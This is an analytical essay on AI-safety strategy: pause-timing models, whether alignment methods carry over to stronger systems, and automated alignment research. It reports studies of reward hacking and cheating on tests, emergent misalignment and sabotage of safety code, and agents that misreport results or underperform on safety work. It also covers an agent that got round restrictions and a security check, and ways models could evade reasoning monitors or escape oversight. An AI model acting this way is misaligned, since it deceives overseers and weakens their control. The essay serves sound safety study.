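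- Finally it becomes very slow.

In Bostrom's model, the best plan for a wide range of starting risks is to pause for a few months or a small number of years after AGI becomes available and before deploying it widely. In many cases, reaching AGI sooner is also better, because the fast phase of safety research then begins earlier. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The model assumes both that this fast phase happens and how large it is.

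Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which strongly affects his results. In his simplest calculation, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with a safe one, which could cure ageing. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

Bostrom's formula treats ordinary death as a background risk of waiting. An average of 40 remaining years of life corresponds to a yearly death rate of 2.5%, far higher than most estimates of the yearly risk of human extinction. In the earlier example, where the launch risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a best wait of about three and a half months. Someone who counts only threats to humanity as a whole, and puts them at 0.2% a year, would wait about 23 years. The two agree about the launch risk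 and the pace of research, but disagree about whether to count the deaths of people who would otherwise have lived to see a cure for ageing.

The tolerance for very high risks and the advice to hurry towards AGI therefore depend heavily on leaving out future generations. Most of the short waits do too, although discounting the future and hoping for a better life after AGI also affect them. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. If safety research really is fastest just after AGI arrives, a month of delay then improves safety more than a month earlier on, and this result depends much less on ethics.

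In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for speeding up AI in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In a footnote, Bostrom allows readers to treat the chance of doom as the expected share of people who die. The 97% threshold would then permit a launch certain to kill almost 97% of people, so long as the rest lived for 1,400 years, and few people would accept that. Bostrom replied to critics of the paper's forum version that its view may be one component of a more plausible ethics, and that it helps to study one component at a time.

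Developers can also use extra time to learn how risky their system is. In a further version of the model, they are uncertain about the risk and run a series of tests, which a riskier system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't. An extra year of testing is worth much less if developers would launch regardless of the results.

### Safety knowledge as a stock

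Bostrom's phases suggest that late research is worth more. But knowledge gained early can protect people from every later AI model. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models safety knowledge as a stock that a company builds up. Gan's model covers only the last stretch before superintelligence, from an AI that fully automates coding to one that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so "early" here means the first months of that stretch, not the years since 2012.

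The monthly hazard of losing control of AI is

(state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e^(−*S*)

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. State hazard comes from running the current model, and step hazard from each gain in capability. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves both. Both kinds of hazard rise with capability, so most of the danger comes at the end. At full speed the stretch lasts 18 months, and three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three.

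Gan studies a plan in which a company spends a year putting all of its compute into safety research and then develops its models along the path it would have followed anyway. The second part takes a small share of the company's compute because the total keeps growing during the safety year. Suppose the company starts with 100 units and would normally use half, or 50 units, to make its models more capable. If compute doubles every six months, it has 400 units a year later, and 50 units are an eighth of that. Six months after that, the original path requires 100 units, but the company has 800, so an eighth is still enough. It reaches every milestone a year late and has seven-eighths of its compute free for safety research or customers.

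At full speed, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 75%. If the company follows the plan and puts all the spare compute into safety, the chance falls to 2%, or to 8% if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes. Customers would get nothing for 30 months and lose about 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

These figures depend on judgements that Gan took from the AI Futures Project. One is the 75% risk of catastrophe. Others have given much lower figures, including 25% from a group of forecasters and medians of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers, though they weren't all asked about the same thing. Another is that strict outside safety checks would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats those checks as a 12-month pause and works out how productive safety research must be for the pause to have that effect. On that basis, a month of safety research at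 the company's usual level of spending removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Because the model assumes that a year of safety work would help, it can show what follows from that assumption but not whether it is true.

The plan also requires the company to keep most of its new computing power out of capability research for 18 months after the pause. A company under pressure from a rival might use that computing power to catch up instead. Gan assumes that the company follows the rule and represents the rival only as a limit on delay. Agreements between countries are left to a separate paper.

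The model partly supports both sides on when to pause. In a second set of calculations, the company pauses for a year, moves its capability research budget into safety and then returns to its usual level of safety spending. If early knowledge keeps its value, the best time to start is immediately, which cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. This holds even if safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, because a late start leaves the earlier models unprotected. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless by the end, the best start moves to about month nine, which leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate start. So in this model, Bostrom's late burst favours a late pause mainly when early lessons also go out of date, and even then the difference is small.

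### Richer societies buy more safety

Useful AI also produces wealth, and economists have a reason to expect a richer society to spend a larger share of its income on safety. Extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, while an extra year of life remains valuable. For example, suppose the benefit of consuming *c* for a year is 5 − 1/*c*. A year of life is then worth four years' income to someone with an income of 1, and nine years' income to someone with an income of 2. The richer person would give up more than twice the share of income to avoid the same risk of death.

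Charles Jones used this reasoning in a 2016 paper to argue that rich societies may want to slow growth, or redirect research towards saving lives. In 2024 he applied it to AI that makes the economy grow faster but carries a fixed risk of extinction each year. Bostrom reports that how long to run such an AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If AI also lengthens lives, people should accept much more risk, because they then stand to gain years of life as well as lose them.

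Houlden's 2024 essay *The AI Dilemma*, which takes its title from Jones, added the option of pausing to work on safety. Because of an error, the original code found the best nearby answer rather than the best overall. Houlden reported in August 2025 that the corrected version found cases in which a pause was worthwhile. Jones later estimated that an existential risk of about 1% could justify spending around 2% of GDP to reduce it.

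Growth could also end the danger sooner. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) start from the idea that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet secure. If the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology, moving faster means spending less time at each dangerous level. Spending 50 years at a hazard of 1% a year gives about a 39% chance of catastrophe, and getting through the same stage in 25 years would cut that chance to 22%. In an earlier version of this research, Aschenbrenner found that growth also helps because a society that gets rich sooner starts spending heavily on safety sooner.

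Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat step risk, also called transition risk, separately. Moving faster doesn't change the total step risk if each advance is equally dangerous at any speed, but it adds risk if hurried advances are more dangerous than careful ones. Alignment researchers mostly worry that hurried advances are more dangerous. A company that trains its next model before it understands the current one takes a bigger step risk than a company that pauses to study the current one first.

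The growth models support a long useful period if AI makes societies much richer and they spend the money on safety before superintelligence arrives. At the usual growth rate of about 3% a year, the world would be about a third richer after ten years, which would help modestly. The gain would be much larger if AI sped up growth, but the danger from AI might then grow faster too. The models also mostly describe a planner who chooses for everyone, whereas an AI company keeps the profits from moving fast and shares the risk with the rest of the world.

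### How productive is safety research?

To get a date from any of these models, people need to know how much risk a year of safety research removes. The table uses Binder's rule with a launch risk that starts at 20%. Only the background hazard and the pace of safety progress vary.

| Yearly fall in launch risk (continuous rate) | Best wait if the background hazard is 0.2% a year | Best wait if it is 2% a year |
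|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 years | 3 years |
| 10% | 23 years | under 2 years |
| 2% | 39 years | none |
| 0.5% | none | none |

The longest waits are justified when safety research is moderately productive, because very productive research finishes quickly and very unproductive research makes waiting pointless. Bostrom finds the same pattern when he counts only existing people. Two experts who both think alignment is going slowly could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to wait, if one thinks the risk is falling by 2% a year and the other by 0.5%.

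The same uncertainty makes it hard for regulators to promise anything. Gan considers a government that wants to cap the monthly hazard at about 5% across all companies and delay AI by no more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If they are less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, they can't do it in time under any rule. If they are at least 69% as productive, pausing first and then following the original path works. If they achieve nothing, a rule that slows development by moving compute to customers and safety research raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points.

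Nobody has measured how productive an early year of safety work is. Researchers can count papers, or test whether a new method makes a model lie less often, but they don't know how much those papers or methods lower the chance of losing control of a much stronger system. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan accepts this as a reason for optimism but doesn't think it gives regulators a number they could use. A usable estimate would also have to include how much of what researchers learn from one generation of models still works on the next.

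## Do methods that align weaker systems carry over to stronger ones?

Engineers usually learn to make a machine safe by studying earlier versions that failed. The case for a long period of useful AI assumes that AI developers can do the same. On this view, commercial systems will show early forms of the problems that superintelligence would have, customers will pay companies to fix those problems, and each generation of well-behaved systems will help people align the next.

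### The case for practice

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety group Redwood Research, argued in 2022 that a lot depends on whether AI is already a big deal before it reaches human level. If it is, many parts of the alignment problem will show up as faults in ordinary products, and companies will assign many people to work on them. Shlegeris had come to see several well-known safety proposals as things engineers would do anyway, such as using existing models to help check the answers of a model in training. Researchers who worry about catastrophe should then look for the problems companies will miss. If AI instead jumps from a minor product to superintelligence, those researchers will have to do most of the work themselves.

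A year earlier, Ajeya Cotra had proposed that researchers seek out this kind of practice. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on a huge amount of text about illness, and the model could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But it was trained to continue internet text, so it tended to imitate the strangers. Getting GPT-3's best advice, and checking whether it was the best the model could produce, is a small version of supervising a system with more knowledge than its supervisors.

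Cotra suggested testing alignment methods with an experiment called sandwiching, which uses a model more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. For example, people who can't program try to train a coding model, perhaps with other models explaining the code to them. Software engineers then check whether the model is as good as one they would have trained themselves. Trying this with a Go program would teach researchers little, because the rules of Go already determine who won. Cotra also hoped that the first models to behave well only under supervision would be too weak to cause a catastrophe.

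OpenAI has built a policy on similar reasoning. According to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to picture AGI as a sudden leap, which is why it at first withheld GPT-2 over fears of misuse. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and it releases each system partly to learn how to make the next one safe, an approach it calls iterative deployment. It accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

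Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages over several months, and Brundage saw this as an early case of iterative deployment. If he is right, a developer can learn from releasing models and still be very cautious about each release.

### How the predictions turned out

Shlegeris was right about the methods. OpenAI has used AI-written criticism to help people spot faults in a model's answers, and AI companies now train models partly on ratings from other models. Companies also have to deal with problems that used to interest mainly theorists, such as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the problem as now widespread in large models. Customers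 who pay for working software will be annoyed by a model that only makes the tests pass, so companies have a reason to fix reward hacking.

OpenAI's best example of learning from use is in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model that could work unsupervised for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way round it. OpenAI's tests had missed the problem, and the company noticed it only while a limited group of staff was using the model. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the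 bad behaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

OpenAI was evaluating its own work, but this is roughly what the optimists had predicted. It depended on people noticing the failures and being able to undo them.

Companies have less reason to fix faults that nobody notices. One reader of Shlegeris's essay replied that training on human approval rewards whatever looks good to the rater, so it can teach a system to hide its problems. Social media shows how customers can reinforce this. Users notice clickbait and complain about it, but someone whose news feed always agrees with them may be happy with it. After companies have spent years fixing what users complain about, most of the remaining faults may be ones that users can't see.

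Companies can also fix faults without learning much. Another reader imagined engineers who give a self-driving car 1,001 patches, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs. The car drives well, but the patches are useless for any other kind of AI. Cotra had expected companies to choose easy tasks and rely on such shortcuts, because they are rarely paid to find a method that would also work on a model 100 times larger. So companies may use customers' money to make products safe much faster than they gain knowledge that carries over to stronger systems.

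### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares make a deeper objection in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers must align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill everyone or resist correction, and that the alignment must still hold afterwards. Developers can test their methods only before the AI becomes that powerful, and a single failure afterwards could leave no chance to try again.

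The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, compares testing a weak AI to testing a colleague you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first make him pretend dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could trick a weak AI into thinking it had real power, but that AI would be different from one they couldn't trick. The supplement also points out that Newton's physics passed an enormous number of tests but fails near the speed of light. Before Einstein, the only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

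The argument doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the point, if there is one, at which AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. AI could reach that point gradually, and people might not know they had passed it.

Yudkowsky accepts that developers learn from earlier systems, but doubts that they learn enough. His example in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* is Mars Observer, a NASA probe launched in 1992. NASA had experience from earlier probes, machines for simulating space, and an excellent grasp of the physics, but it lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The probable cause was that fuel vapours had leaked during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced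 those conditions.

A plan to fix problems later can fail too. In 1982 NASA sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a battery software update that accidentally overwrote its antenna-pointing software. The lander could no longer receive updates, so NASA couldn't correct the mistake. Yudkowsky worries that an AI's alignment could fail similarly, by damaging people's ability to correct the AI.

### The reply from continuity

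Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks this picture divides the future too sharply. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, he expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and given somewhat more responsibility. Bob would start as an intern, become a manager and perhaps run a real town before anyone made him dictator. To surprise everyone at the end, he would have to hide his intentions perfectly in every job while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak finds very unlikely. He thinks people could still fail, but by ignoring many warnings rather than missing their only chance.

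Yudkowsky replied that however smoothly AI improves, developers must still move from a stage where they can learn from failures to one where failures kill them. The disagreement depends largely on which ability AI gains first. If AIs could take over the world before they can reliably hide bad aims, developers will probably see bad aims in weaker models before any model is strong enough to act on them. If models can reliably hide bad aims long before they could take over, developers can catch and study only the models too weak to hide them, and must then trust that what they learned still holds for models strong enough to take over. One participant in the online discussion of Barak's review raised this second case, and added that models that get caught may differ in important ways from models that don't.

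Barak therefore has to assume that bad aims become visible before models can hide them, and that developers remove those aims instead of teaching models to hide them better. He also has to assume that the most dangerous systems will be scaled-up versions of current ones. Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that a real chance of taking over would change an AI's behaviour in ways that don't show up in weaker models. That is plausible, but new conditions don't always change how something behaves. Another participant gave the example of a machine built in America, which usually works in Australia too.

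A longer period of useful AI gives developers more models to study, but those models help most if researchers also get better at detecting hidden aims.

If Barak is right about continuity, today's failures matter as much as today's successes. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he doubts that safety methods that show no sign of working on current models will work on later ones. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out that current models still lie to users, cheat on tasks and give dangerous answers to cleverly worded requests, despite their developers' best efforts. They expect much harder problems to appear only once people could no longer recover from a failure. Today's failures make it harder to argue that practice has already produced reliable methods, but they don't prove that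 the problems are unsolvable, because companies may tolerate a small rate of lying in a product that is still worth selling.

### Training that spreads

For a method to carry over, developers need to know what a model learns from their training, and several experiments suggest that they often don't. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

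Control experiments helped explain why. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect didn't appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

Those examples were deliberately bad, but later that year MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that something similar could happen by accident. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming tasks where it could cheat. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to reason about harmful goals and tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent,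 so a company that tested only the chats would have thought it had fixed the problem.

Anthropic found that when it told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other bad behaviour. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both the problem and the remedy in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. The model was trained on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. By the end of training it cheated nearly every time and had become more misaligned in unrelated scenarios, such as one that gave it a chance to frame a human colleague. With inoculation prompting, it scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. But Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in the models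 they tested.

Jose and Stastny then tried to protect a model from becoming unsafe during later training that its developers didn't control. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. This seemed to work, since the model said that it approved of such cheating, applied the idea to related questions and defended it in debates. But when they trained it to cheat, it became more misaligned than the unprotected model. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the unprotected model.

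Jose and Stastny found that documents could reliably steer a model when they taught it a new association, but not when they had to override an old one. The model had passed a wide range of tests of what it believed, but those tests didn't predict what it would learn next, which bears directly on whether safety carries over. The study covered only one model of moderate size, so larger models may respond differently.

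Developers often train a new model on answers written by an existing one, which can pass on faults as well as good behaviour. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that the new model can learn to cheat if just 1% of those answers involve cheating. Reinforcement learning then strengthens this tendency and spreads it to other kinds of task.

### Weaker systems as supervisors

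People could try to control AI smarter than themselves with a chain of supervisors. They would check a slightly stronger AI, use it to check a stronger one, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested how well this might work by having language models play four games:

- In Mafia, a group of villagers tries to identify a secret killer.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
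- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another looks for it.
- In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

They measured general ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. They then calculated the best number of links for a chain covering a 400-point gap. With that number, the chance that every link would hold was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These chances fell further for stronger systems.

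Dividing the process into more steps makes each one easier, but every step has to succeed. Ten independent steps that each have a 95% chance of success have only about a 60% chance of all succeeding. This calculation leaves out the possibility that developers might notice a failed step and try again. Barak and Yudkowsky disagree about whether developers could do that near the end of the process.

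The debate results are somewhat encouraging, because more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. If real oversight works like this, it could improve as AI does. But the experiment relied on the debaters opposing each other, and advanced AIs might cooperate to deceive the judge. The other games were also simpler than real life. The hidden code was often obvious to humans, and a model good at describing an escape in a game may be unable to carry one out.

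Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told the AI news site Transformer that basic versions of such oversight had worked better than he expected. But he also expects many methods to break once models are far beyond human ability, according to the site's article *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, told the site that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman.

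Alignment can fail to carry over even when the models don't become more capable. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that cooperative AI agents that behaved acceptably alone behaved less safely in a team. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, with each agent keeping to its own part of the job and none dealing with risks to the whole project. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have a coordinating agent write down the safety requirements for the whole team. The team then behaved about as safely as a single agent, which suggests that agents need both to know the team's safety goals and to have the authority to pursue them.

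Researchers found that remedy by experimenting on existing models, which is a good example of how useful AI can help alignment. But the remedy worked because the individual agents were already fairly well aligned, and a safety lead with bad aims could make matters worse.

### A safeguard that may weaken with progress

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which gives people a chance to spot a bad plan early. In one of the incidents OpenAI described in July 2026, the long-running model wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to get round a security check.

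Monitoring a model's written reasoning works as a safeguard only while the model needs to write its reasoning down and doesn't disguise it. A more capable model might solve hard problems without writing anything down, or learn to control what its reasoning shows. Companies could then weaken the safeguard unintentionally by making their models more capable.

Visible reasoning is still worth using, and what people learn from it now may help them build other safeguards. But its success with weaker models may be a poor guide to how well it will work on stronger ones. A method like Debate might work better as AI becomes more capable. Researchers judging whether a method will carry over may therefore learn more from whether it improves or gets worse as models become more capable than from how well it works today.

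### When the method changes

All these experiments used language models, but in the 2010s many researchers expected AGI to come from agents that learned by trial and error in games. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go by playing millions of games against itself. An agent trained like this would know nothing about human values, so researchers worked on ways to teach it values from scratch. Language models learned a lot about human values from human writing, which made much of that work less urgent. Transformer reports that this shift has made some researchers more optimistic about alignment, but a model can understand a value without acting on it.

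One method that carried over to stronger systems was learning from human feedback. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked better. Three years later, OpenAI used similar comparisons to train a language model to summarise Reddit posts, and people preferred its summaries to those the original posters wrote. The same approach then helped turn language models into chatbots such as ChatGPT.

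The concept of reward hacking also carried over to stronger systems. In 2016 an OpenAI agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race. The 2020 summarising model produced strange, repetitive text when its developers trained it too hard to get a high score. Today's coding agents sometimes cheat on tests. Researchers recognised the problem each time but had to find new ways to deal with it.

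From 2024, companies relied more heavily on reinforcement learning to train models that reason and carry out long tasks. Some safeguards built for chatbots proved too limited for these models. Anthropic's experiment showed that training a model to behave well in chats may not make it behave well when it acts as an agent. OpenAI found that approving actions one at a time can miss a harmful plan whose separate steps all look acceptable. But researchers could also read the reasoning these models wrote out, a safeguard that researchers working on game-playing agents never had.

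Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how AI might come to work like a brain, expects a bigger change, from language models to a more powerful kind of AI that learns much as a brain does, by trying things and building its own model of the world. He thinks such AI is possible because humans invented language and science without any text to imitate. Language models, in his view, get most of their ability from imitating people. The new systems wouldn't pick up human habits that way, so their developers would have to specify what the systems found rewarding, and Byrnes doesn't think anyone knows how to do that safely. Much of today's work on language models would then be of little use for aligning them. He also expects these systems to go from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly, which would leave little time to develop new methods.

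Barak accepts that superintelligence might need completely different methods. He argues that this possibility should make people expect superintelligence later and worry less about current models. But the extra time wouldn't help alignment much if researchers spent it studying the wrong kind of system.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the leading method changes every five years and each change makes half of existing safety knowledge useless. Researchers would have five years' worth of work from the current period, half that from the previous one, a quarter from the one before, and so on. However long they worked, they would never have more than ten years' worth of usable knowledge, and one more change just before superintelligence would leave them with at most five. The real losses are unknown, and some ideas have lasted through every change so far.

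Today's safety work is most likely to carry over if superintelligence arrives soon, because developers would probably build it from something like current models, unless automated researchers found a new method first. If it arrives decades from now, how much carries over depends on the reason for the delay. Under a legal cap on capabilities, researchers could spend the extra years studying systems much like those companies would build once the cap was lifted. But if progress stalls because current methods can't go any further, the superintelligence that eventually follows may be a kind of system that nobody has practised aligning.

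## Can useful AI do the alignment research?

If today's methods don't carry over to superintelligence, researchers will need new ones, and AI could do much of the work of finding them. AI companies have counted on this for years. OpenAI's 2022 essay *Our approach to alignment research* argued that AI needs only human-level skill in the relevant fields to do alignment research as well as people, and that these narrower systems should be easier to align than anything much smarter than humans. A year later, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to build an automated alignment researcher. It disbanded the team in 2024, but Anthropic has taken up the idea.

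If the idea works, a longer period of useful AI could help a great deal, because the products of that period would do the research that people can't finish alone. It depends on three claims:

- People can check alignment research more easily than they can produce it.
- Systems that are safe enough to use are capable enough to help.
- The help arrives before the danger does.

In their treaty proposal, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute grant that using AI to do alignment research might work if companies became much more careful. But they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

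### Is the research easy to check?

The best evidence that people can check such work comes from problems with a clear score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. Each method was scored by how much of the performance gap it closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% within five days, for about $18,000. The researchers also reported that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have.

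But the agents cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They worked out some of the hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. On maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, which let them ignore the weak supervisor altogether. One of the agents' better ideas made no clear difference when the researchers tried it on a full-size commercial model, though the researchers suspect they set it up badly.

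AI's reports on its own work can also mislead. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper on the human method and had no internet access, but each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training.

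Both write-ups suggested success, but the models had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both also presented borrowed ideas as new. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the paper in training, scored higher but didn't mention that its method came from the paper. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves, even with a known answer for comparison.

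Many questions in alignment research have no known answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), argues that automating this research could go catastrophically wrong even if no AI tries to sabotage it. The paper's main concern is the decision about whether the next model is safe. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, because they can't settle the question by giving a powerful model real power and watching what it does. They then have to judge how much each test shows, which people are often bad at, and a model trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

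AI may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for a model's hidden aims in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the filename would reveal to the model that it was being tested.

Even correct studies can mislead people who combine their results wrongly. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of secretly pursuing its own aims. Ten studies look for those aims, and each has a 50% chance of missing them if they exist. If all ten find nothing and their errors are independent, the chance that the model has secret aims falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten share a flaw that would make any model look safe. The chance that the model has secret aims is then about 9%. Studies by copies of one AI are especially likely to share a flaw, because the copies have the same training.

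People can probably check research done by AI quickly when they have a score that is hard to cheat. Nobody has shown that they can do the same for the judgement that matters most, which is whether a new model is safe to use, given all the evidence.

### Are safe systems capable enough?

Scher and colleagues argue that early AGI may be too weak to solve the alignment problems of superintelligence quickly. A more capable system would, in their view, have a better chance, but building it risks the catastrophe that the research is meant to prevent. They also doubt that the early systems will be aligned or controllable, or that anyone could have good reason to think they are.

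Anthropic's best reply is an August 2026 experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. The agents proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the score and tried again. They weren't allowed to copy a stronger model's answers. They found methods that improved behaviour for all ten faults, including on a test they had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

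The agents also beat 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. But the agents could test about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't revise theirs. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with an average of 20% for the human proposals. It's fairer to compare the best method from each group, and Anthropic reports that the agents' best did only 20% better than the researchers' best.

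In the same study, a weaker model helped align a stronger one, which is close to what the companies hope to do with each new generation. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. However, the two models were almost equally capable, and the early version had already had some alignment training. The score also covered only the ten known faults, and people had chosen those faults and built the tests.

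AI did much worse when it had to decide what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the main questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model is used to. Claude had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for each question. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results as conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

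The agents handled all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken machines without help. They began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' first attempts. But they dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and spent less than half of their budget for model use. One agent tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no such signal could work. AI reviewers were more lenient than the human experts but pointed out many of the same flaws. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

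Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make their results look better. Their study covered only two papers, the graders knew that AI had written the work, and some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon undergo runaway self-improvement. A second run of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

The newest models are better than the ones in these tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models are quickly improving at the skills AI research needs, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

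Models that are safe enough to use today can therefore help fix known faults, but they don't yet have the judgement to find a new approach to alignment. It is less clear whether they will stay safe as they gain that judgement. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of it involved resubmitting the same method to get a better score by chance, and it was easy to spot because the agents usually wrote down what they were doing. More worryingly, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A model that underperforms deliberately would be worse than one that lacks the skill, because people might take its failures as proof that a good idea doesn't work.

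### Will the help arrive in time?

The skills that make AI good at alignment research also make it good at increasing AI's capabilities, because both kinds of research involve reading papers, writing code and running experiments. Making a training script run faster, for example, is as useful for making a model more powerful as for making it safer. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that randomly gave people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 for this task. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6.

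Capability research may gain more from AI help than alignment research, because it usually has better measures of progress. A developer can train a model, test it on hard problems and see within days whether it has improved. Chen and colleagues could test for known faults in a similar way, but they think more serious faults may appear only after an AI has worked for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. They warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities.

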